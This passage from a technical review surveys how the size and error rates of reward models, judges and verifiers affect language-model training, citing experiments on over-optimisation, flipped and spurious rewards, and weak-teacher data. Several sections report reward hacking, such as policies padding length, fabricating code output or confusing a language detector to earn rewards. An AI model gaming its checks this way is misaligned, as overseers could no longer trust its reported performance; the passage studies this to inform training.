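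But the highest average, 1,645, came from an 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge. It leads the 4B policy with the 14B judge by only 15 points, which means about a 52% chance of winning a comparison. With one run per setting, that lead is too small to rank one above the other.

The two combinations also take about the same compute to train, by a rough count that leaves out prompts and dropped pairs. A policy of size $N$ needs about $10N$ operations per token of its own responses, and a judge of size $M$ that reads each response twice needs about $4M$. Both combinations total about 96 billion operations per token. After training, the 4B policy would take half as much compute to run as the other policy.

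The 1,645 rating measures the quality of the final stories, and a larger model probably writes better stories before any training. The rating therefore doesn't prove that a 4B judge is good enough for an 8B policy. Raychev and colleagues didn't train an 8B policy with an 8B or 14B judge, so nobody knows how much it would have gained from one.

These comparisons also differ from Gao and colleagues' in when training stopped. The runs lasted about 460 steps, and the six highest-rated all peaked at step 420 or later, two of them at step 460, so their ratings may have kept rising with more training. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, weakening the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest rating from under 400 to over 1,100, which also suggests those policies weren't yet over-optimised.

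#### More accurate judges, worse policies

Reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges of the same size did, when both judged a fixed set of human-written stories. But they trained worse policies in seven of the eight settings that Raychev and colleagues tried:

| Policy | Judge | Judge compared with policy | Answer-only lead in Elo, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
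| 0.6B | 4B | Larger | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | Larger | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | Smaller | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | Smaller | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | Same size | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | Larger | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | Larger | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | Smaller | 243 (189 to 343) |

Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals only cover uncertainty from the particular comparisons the reference judge made, and repeating the training could give different numbers.

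Raychev and colleagues found the same pattern between two checkpoints of a single 4B reasoning judge. It agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy.

Accuracy can mislead partly because the test pairs are human-written stories, while during training the judge compares the policy's stories, which keep changing. A judge could be excellent on human-written stories and poor on the policy's. Some errors also matter more than others. Two judges with the same accuracy will push the policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs.

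One run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge showed clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating under the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. Across the eight settings, policies with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies with answer-only judges.

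These results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods. They suggest that a judge rewarded only for its final verdict may learn reasoning that works on the training stories but fails on new ones, but they didn't test this.

#### Policy size again

With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked much sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4B policy at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. This looks like the effect that Gao and colleagues expected but didn't find.

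The two results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues located the peaks by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues located them by training step. If the 8B policy moved away from its starting point faster, it could have peaked at the same KL divergence as the others but in fewer steps. Gao and colleagues' larger policy instead moved less per step, but they used a different training algorithm. Raychev and colleagues recorded KL divergence but don't consider those records reliable enough to settle the question.

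Policy size can't be the whole explanation, because with an answer-only judge of the same 4B size, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450. Gao and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't show that a small reward model is, in general, equally safe for a policy of any size. That may depend on the kind of reward model.

#### Doubts about the reference judge

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge how much their results depend on one reference judge, an answer-only model from the same family as the judges it evaluates. If fine-tuned answer-only models share preferences about stories that reasoning models lack, the reference judge would favour policies trained by answer-only judges, whether or not people would prefer those policies' stories.

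As a check, a second, much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from 4B policies, taken from the step where each policy had its highest rating. It chose the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. It did so in 17 of 40 comparisons when the policies had trained with 4B judges and in 25 of 40 when they had trained with 14B judges.

That is weaker support than the Elo ratings predict. With 4B judges, the answer-only policy's best rating was 135 points higher, which should mean winning about 68% of comparisons. It won 42.5%, and the top of the 95% interval is 57.8%. With 14B judges, the ratings predict about 82%, and it won 62.5%. An exact match was unlikely, because the second judge used different instructions and because choosing each run's best point by the reference judge's ratings inflates both policies' ratings. Still, the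 advantage of answer-only judges may be much smaller than the main results suggest, or specific to the reference judge.

Repetition across the stories is another reason for doubt. For the 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated step had the same opening line. The reference judge compares stories two at a time, so it can't detect this pattern, which a person would notice after reading a few stories.

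The study also covers only one kind of writing, where taste matters and there is no correct answer. The findings on judge size seem more reliable than those on reasoning, because they agree with Gao and colleagues' results from other models and tasks. But a reference judge from the same family graded those runs too.

### What benchmarks show

Benchmarks offer a check that doesn't rely on a reference judge from the same family. In early experiments for Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained one 7B policy against reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B.

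Training with the 72B reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests where another language model grades the responses. Its advantage was clearest after a style correction, which removes the credit a response gets for things like length and formatting. The policy trained with the 7B reward model lost much of its score under this correction. It had raised its reward largely by writing longer responses, whereas response length stayed much steadier with the 72B model.

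On RewardBench, the 7B reward model picked the better response 92.0% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the 72B model. It would be hard to tell from this gap alone that the 7B model can misjudge responses because of their length.

Mathematics is a stricter test because the answers are either right or wrong. On the 2025 AIME, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3% higher than the one trained with the 7B model. The difference on coding benchmarks was within 1%.

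More careful training could fix some of the 7B reward model's problems. With a KL penalty alone, training was stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss over each response before averaging across responses extended this to 550 steps, and squeezing the rewards into the range −1 to 1 extended it to 950. The ArenaHard score rose each time, from 46.6 to 48.7 and then 50.8. The style-corrected score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 but then fell to 45.8, so the last change seems to have improved style more than substance. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without any of these measures.

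In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared 9B and 32B reward models for training a 9B policy. They trained both reward models in nearly the same way, using human preferences for chat and correctness labels for reasoning problems. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, which started at 50.7. GRPO is an alternative to PPO that needs no value function.

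| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The 9B reward model produced more than half of the larger one's improvement with PPO and four responses per prompt, and about four-fifths with sixteen responses. Sampling more responses seems to partly make up for using a smaller reward model.

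By the same rough count as before, GRPO with the 9B reward model and sixteen responses takes about 2.8 times as much compute as GRPO with the 32B model and four responses. It also scored slightly lower, at 53.1 against 53.6. The difference could be chance, but the larger reward model did at least as well with about a third of the compute. The smaller reward model therefore didn't save money here, which is the usual argument for using one.

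On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better than the one trained with the 32B model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data. Wang and colleagues' results point to another possibility, that the policy trained with the smaller model picked up a style that the benchmark's grading favours. Larger reward models have helped more consistently on problems with right answers than on chat.

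### Runs with a reward model smaller than the policy

Many of these experiments compare a large reward model with an even larger one. Only some of them had a weak supervisor in the strict sense:

| Study | Reward model smaller than the policy | Reward model the same size or larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B policy with most reward models, from 3M upwards; 6B policy with 12M and 3B | 1.2B policy with 1.2B and 3B |
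| Raychev and colleagues | 4B policy with 0.6B and 1.7B; 8B policy with 4B | 0.6B and 1.7B policies with 4B; 4B policy with 4B, 8B and 14B |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6B and 1.7B, choosing among a 4B model's responses | 4B, choosing among a 4B model's responses |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 7B policy with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B |
| Hou and colleagues | 200B policy with 32B | 9B policy with 9B and 32B |

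Wang and colleagues didn't test weak supervision directly, because their 7B reward model was the same size as the policy. Even at that size, it encouraged padding. A smaller one might well have been worse, but they didn't test one.

Hou and colleagues' 200B policy is the largest trained with a reward model smaller than itself. Under a 32B reward model, a 9B policy gained an average of 4.4% on three reasoning benchmarks, while the 200B policy gained 1.9%. The 32B reward model was therefore good enough for the 200B policy in the weakest sense, that the policy improved. Gains also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model, which was at least as large as every policy it scored, so the 32B reward model's size may not explain the 200B policy's smaller gain. Larger policies may start with fewer mistakes that this kind of training can fix.

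## How much error in the reward training tolerates

A smaller reward model makes more errors than a larger one, and different ones, so comparing sizes can't show whether the number or the kind of error matters. Researchers can separate the two by deliberately corrupting a correct reward, such as a check against a known answer. One policy learned almost as well with 40% of its rewards reversed, but others collapsed because of an error that affected few responses when training began.

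### Why random errors can be survivable

Take a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. It rejects correct answers at a rate FN (false negatives) and accepts wrong ones at a rate FP (false positives). A correct answer then earns $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the average gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FN} - \mathrm{FP}.$$

The gap between the two averages matters more than either average, because training compares answers with each other. GRPO, for example, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of all the sampled answers to the same problem.

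If the verifier flips each reward with probability $p$, both error rates equal $p$, and the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers is $1-2p$. At $p = 0.4$, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. The gap of 0.2 still favours correct answers, but detecting it takes many answers. With ten answers of each kind, the standard error of the gap is 0.22, larger than the gap itself. With a thousand of each, it is 0.02. At $p = 0.5$ the gap is zero, and above that training favours wrong answers.

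Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a model of the whole training run. The model predicts that the policy learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero and collapses if $J$ is negative, and that noise mostly affects how fast it learns. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

Verifier errors can also lower the policy's final accuracy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a KL penalty makes final accuracy depend on $J$. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds of a correct answer are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that starts right half the time, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to nearly 100%, while one that flips 40% of its verdicts raises it to 88%, however long training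 lasts.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when none were reversed. At 50%, training failed. The tolerance also depended on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although a gap of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.

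Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) ran a similar test on short Python exercises, each with three unit tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and repeated the main runs three to six times. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. They had only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

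Both results come from reversing every answer to a question together. Lv and colleagues expected reversing individual answers to do little lasting harm but didn't test it. Plesner and colleagues tested it and found it more harmful than reversing whole groups. Qwen3 8B reached 90.0 with clean training. At a 10% noise rate, it reached 89.1 with whole groups reversed, 86.4 with individual answers reversed and 85.4 with individual test results reversed. The 86.4 and 85.4 figures come from two runs each.

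The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If the policy writes eight correct answers to a problem, they all earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping all eight rewards changes nothing, but flipping only one makes a correct answer look like the only failure in its group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, that answer gets an advantage (its learning signal) of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38 each. As the policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so more of its updates come from reward errors like this one.

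Plesner and colleagues also left the formatting penalty intact. Answers without a proper code block always lost a quarter of a point, even when the test results were pure noise. Some of the improvement under heavy noise may therefore come from better formatting.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a gap of zero teaches nothing, coin-toss rewards should be useless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that they weren't. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards and measured the change on MATH-500:

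| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The effect was largely specific to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the true reward clearly did better than the others on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

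The starting score is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared baselines in several papers of this kind with official and standardised evaluations. In its review *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research gives this paper's reported baseline as 49.4% and the better estimate as 64.3%. If the scores after training are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

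The cause of the gain is still unsettled. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for those without, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute the rise to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already does often, whatever the reward.

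Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included widely used math benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

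Contamination may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs become less varied. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training and found that the effect depended on both the version and the prompt. Prompts made of random tokens led to a very different final accuracy when a math instruction was attached.

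Whichever explanation is right, a policy that improves under a small judge may have improved for reasons unrelated to the judge's verdicts. A training run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on those verdicts. The problem is worst in Qwen models, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used one.

### Errors that follow a pattern

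The gap $J$ is an average over all wrong answers. It can be large even if the verifier always accepts one particular kind.

Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and the verifier rejects a tenth of its correct answers at random. It also accepts 2% of the wrong ones, all of which share some trick, such as a certain phrase. $J$ is then 0.88, which looks excellent. But the trick earns 1 every time, while a correct answer earns 0.9 on average. In a simplified version of Rad and colleagues' model, the share of each kind of answer grows in proportion to $e^{\text{reward}\times\text{time}}$:

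| Training time | Correct | Trick | Other wrong answers | $J$ on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 52% | 48% | under 0.1% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 13% | 87% | under 0.1% | −0.10 |

Early on, the policy improves almost as it would with a good verifier. If the same 2% of false positives had fallen at random on wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have reached 97% by time 5 and kept rising. In the case with the trick, an audit of the verifier before training would have found nothing alarming.

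In this toy model, the trick has an advantage only because the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. In practice, it can also earn a reward on problems the policy can't solve.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, adding one fault at a time to a correct verifier. Moderate random noise mainly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mainly caused a delay, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

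Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually still did the sum properly, but with "python" the policy learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output.

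Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and how often it accompanies correct answers. A behaviour that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear if it is rare, because the genuine rewards discourage it.

They also showed that a verifier that makes fewer errors can train a worse policy. When the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value, the policy stopped improving too early. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors, but the policy did worse, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

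Using the correct verifier on every tenth training step largely prevented the early plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning. A developer who hopes to correct a cheap judge's errors by occasionally using an expensive one may therefore need to use the expensive one often.

Wrong reference answers can also follow a pattern, because the policy tends to make the same mistakes as the model that produced them. Label quality appears to matter more than Shao and colleagues' results suggested. Their incorrect labels lowered scores by only 5 points compared with true ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rechecked labels of this kind, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong ones were correct. With these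 removed, training entirely on wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. Averaged over five math benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%.

### Accuracy and spread of reward-model scores

Reward models usually give graded scores, so their error rate doesn't measure how strongly they separate good responses from bad. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained policies with reward models of different accuracy and found that moderately accurate ones gave the best results, as graded by independent, highly accurate models. The paper attributes this to moderate accuracy making training more balanced and stable. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues later found that the less accurate of two checkpoints trained the better policy.

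*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a different reason why accuracy can mislead. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still teach slowly if its scores are bunched together. Let $\theta_y$ be the adjustable quantity that sets how likely the policy is to write response $y$, and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. The effect of changing $\theta_y$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big).$$

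In a policy-gradient update, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. If two equally likely responses score 0.9 and 0.1, the push on the better one is 0.2. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the push is only 0.005, forty times weaker. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as GRPO does, makes the push equally strong in both cases but also magnifies any noise in the scores.

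The relevant spread is in the reward model's scores for responses that the current policy writes. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses but give another's nearly equal scores, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

Lv and colleagues trained 7B policies on open-ended requests using three checkpoints of a 7B reward model, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate only 4 points above the one trained with the 75% model, but about 25 points above the one trained with the 65% model. The variance of the reward scores fell along with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower accuracy or lower variance made the policies worse.

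### Error rates of small verifiers

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several kinds of verifier. The gap in the last column follows from the first two:

| Verifier and test | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
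| Weak judge with a medical marking scheme | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a science marking scheme | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

All five gaps are well above the 0.2 at which Lv and colleagues' policy still learned, so any of the verifiers would be accurate enough for training if their errors were random. But in one of the surveyed studies, which tested a verifier without reference answers, the false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so it would have withheld rewards on the problems from which the policy had most to learn.

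In another surveyed study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of rewards at random, so the reward was right only 60% of the time, yet their policy gained 67 points. The tasks differ, but no single tolerable error rate fits both results.

Plesner and colleagues tested real judges in the programming set-up they had used for artificial noise. Each judge read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With Qwen3 4B as judge, half the size of the policy, the policy's score peaked at 70.4 early in training and ended at 65.2. With Qwen3 30B-A3B (about 3B active parameters), it peaked at 87.1 and ended at 86.9. The untrained policy scored 48.7, and clean training peaked at 90.0. Both judges approved over 90% of correct results, but more of the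 4B judge's approvals were mistaken. The scores the 4B judge gave kept rising while the true score fell, which looks like over-optimisation, although there was only one run per judge.

So the 4B judge was good enough to improve the policy, but far from good enough to replace the tests. The experiments with flipped rewards did not predict this. They show that the training algorithm can average out errors unrelated to what the policy writes, and at what error rate it no longer can. They can't establish a safe error rate for a small judge, because its mistakes depend on the response and the policy can learn to write more responses that the judge gets wrong. To find a safe rate, a developer has to measure the judge's errors on the policy's own outputs, both early and late in training.

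A small verifier may be safer in a narrower role. *TinyV* (2025) describes one with 1.5B parameters that reviews only answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. In an audit of 226,000 such rejections, 38.5% of the answers were correct, and most of these had been rejected because the rules couldn't handle their language, format or notation. Gupta and Joshi report that the small verifier adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer.

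This arrangement can only add acceptances, so it exchanges false negatives for false positives. If the rules reject a share $a$ of correct answers and never accept wrong ones, and the small model rescues a share $s$ of the rejected correct answers while accepting a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$J = 1 - a(1-s) - f.$$

The gap widens only if $as$ is larger than $f$. With the rule-based checker in the table, even a small model that rescued every correct answer would widen the gap only if it accepted fewer than 10.4% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

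## Training data written by smaller models

A model can get worse when it is trained to imitate a weaker model's text. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses from weaker chat models, and its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Small models can still write useful training data, but something else, such as an answer key or an even worse response for comparison, is usually needed to separate the useful part from the mistakes.

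### Three attempts for the price of one

Bansal and colleagues compared solutions generated by Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B at equal compute. The problems came from GSM-8K, a set of school word problems, and from the harder MATH. At a low compute budget, the 27B model generated one solution per problem and the 9B model generated three. At a high budget, the 27B model generated ten and the 9B model thirty. The researchers used an answer key to discard wrong solutions.

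Bansal and colleagues measured coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) and diversity (the average number of different correct solutions per problem). They also estimated the false positive rate, the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

A little arithmetic explains why the weaker model can win on coverage. Suppose the 27B model solves a certain problem 40% of the time and the 9B model 20% of the time. Three attempts by the 9B model include a correct one with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$, which beats the 27B model's single attempt at 0.40. With thirty attempts against ten, both probabilities are above 0.99, so the advantage nearly vanishes. The measured gaps shrank in the same way. The table shows how far the 9B model's data exceeded the 27B model's:

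| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 11% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Diversity | 86% | 125% | 134% | 158% |

The 9B model's false positive rate was also higher, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM-8K. Bansal and colleagues rated only 50 solutions from each model by hand, so the MATH gap amounts to three or four solutions. A larger automatic check with Gemini 1.5 Pro also showed a higher rate for the 9B model.

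They then fine-tuned three students on each dataset for the same number of steps, so the students given the larger dataset didn't train for longer. The next table shows each student's relative gain from using the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's. A relative gain of 5.8% would raise a score from 40% to 42.3%.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
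|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | About equal |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Only the 27B student learned from a model smaller than itself. It improved more when trained on the 9B model's solutions than on its own, with the same compute used to generate each set. This advantage mostly disappeared on Functional MATH, a separate test of whether the skills transfer. The 9B model's data contained more correct answers with faulty reasoning, but this did not visibly harm the students. Gemini 1.5 Pro found such errors about as often in students trained on either model's data.

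The benefit came from the number of attempts. When both models wrote one solution per problem, students trained on the 9B model's data did worse than those trained on the 27B model's. Students also scored lower when the data kept only one correct solution for each problem solved in the thirty attempts, so seeing several solutions to the same problem helps. Splitting the budget between the two models produced worse 7B and 27B students than using it all on the 9B model.

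Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, using prices because the models' sizes aren't public. Flash cost a thirty-fifth as much as Pro per output token in August 2024. Students trained on 35 Flash solutions per problem did better than students trained on one Pro solution, with relative gains of 10.9% to 31.6%. Even five Flash solutions per problem, at a seventh of Pro's cost, gave better results. But Flash was probably more capable than the Gemma students, so this is better evidence for using cheaper teachers than for using teachers weaker than their students. Prices are also an imperfect measure of compute because they include the seller's margin.

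### How much depends on the answer key

The result for Gemma reversed when the answer key was not used to filter solutions. More than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong final answers, and students trained on unfiltered solutions did slightly better with the 27B model's data. Filtering with a language model as the judge cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but students still did slightly better with the 27B model's data.

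This makes sense because the 9B model's extra attempts included failures, which stayed in the unfiltered training data. Without filtering, Flash's data still beat Pro's, but the 7B and 9B students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35.

The value of checking answers also depends on how often the model generating them is wrong. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, found that verifying answers had relatively little effect. Their main generator was Llama 3.1 70B, which already solved 94.6% of GSM-8K problems, so a filter had few errors to remove, far fewer than a weak supervisor would usually make.

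On chat requests, which often have no single right answer, students trained on Flash's responses again did better than students trained on Pro's when both sets of responses cost the same to generate. The students were scored on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions. On coding tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that the benefit of the cheaper model depended on the setting.

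### What a student can learn from flawed reasoning

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) directly measures the value of the answer key for longer solutions. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Smaller Qwen2.5 models wrote one trace for each problem in the harder part of MATH. Unlike the students, these smaller models had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

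The paper's abstract reports that weak traces recover close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. The figure comes from one pairing on one benchmark, a 7B student with a 1.5B supervisor, tested on MATH and trained only on traces with correct answers. Yuan and colleagues calculated it like the performance gap recovered, but with the same student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling:

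$$\frac{79.0 - 59.0}{80.2 - 59.0} = 94.3\%.$$

The 59.0 in the formula is the supervisor's score. The student itself scored 60.2 before training, so the supervisor was far smaller but almost as accurate. With a much weaker supervisor, the choice of baseline makes a large difference. The last column below recalculates the recovery from the student's own starting score:

| Supervisor and its score | Traces used | Student's score | Recovery from the supervisor's score | Recovery from the student's starting score |
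|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 59.0 | All | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B, 59.0 | Correct answers only | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5B, 32.2 | All | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B, 32.2 | Correct answers only | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |

In the third row, the student lost 8.2 points and still "recovered" 41% of the gap. Filtering the traces with the answer key turned that loss into a gain of 9 points. Filtering also raised the student's score by 7.8 points when it learned from the better supervisor, even though fewer traces were left to train on.

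Training the 7B student only on the 1.5B model's traces with incorrect answers still raised its MATH score by 10 points, to 70.2. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7 to 43.8, compared with 45.6 after training on all traces and 50.8 after training on only those with correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the form of the reasoning. A trace can show how to break a problem into steps and work through them at length, even if a calculation is wrong. In one of their examples, the student's response grew from 307 tokens to 984 after training, and the student kept the structure of the supervisor's reasoning while correcting its numerical errors.

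A comparison of supervisors supports this explanation. The 7B student scored 67.2 on MATH with traces from a 32B model without reasoning training, and 71.2 with traces from the 1.5B model with reasoning training. Increasing the supervisor's size from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference when it had no reasoning training. With reasoning-trained supervisors, the 32B student's MATH score rose by 11.4% when the supervisor grew from 1.5B to 7B, but by only another 0.4% when it grew to 32B.

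Part of the gain may have come from the choice of student. The 7B student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score also rose when Shao and colleagues trained it with random and format-only rewards. Almost any training that gets this model to answer in the expected way may raise its score. Before training, it scored 13.6 on Minerva, another mathematics test, well below the 1.5B supervisor's 21.3, which suggests that its starting scores understate what it could do. The 14B and 32B students also improved, and they weren't specialised in mathematics, but they too came from the Qwen2.5 family.

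On the AMC competition test, the student trained on weak traces scored 62.5, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 57.5. The test has 40 problems, so the lead is only two problems. The saving in training time is clearer, since fine-tuning on the traces took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. That excludes the time needed to train the supervisor to reason, but one supervisor can write traces for many students.

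### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng and colleagues found a way to use weak text without an answer key. The chat responses that had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average were the preferred responses in a set of preference pairs. When they trained the same model on the full pairs with DPO, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.5. The preferred responses were unchanged, but DPO also used the contrast between each one and a worse response.

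This is delta learning, the approach that Olmo 3's developers later used. A toy experiment makes the effect easy to see. Geng and colleagues took a 3B Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it on responses with fewer:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
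| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training a student to imitate responses worse than its own pulls it back towards their quality. With a preference pair, the student learns the difference between two responses, in this case more headings, and can go further than either of them. But the pair doesn't show when to stop, and the trained model turned almost every word into a heading.

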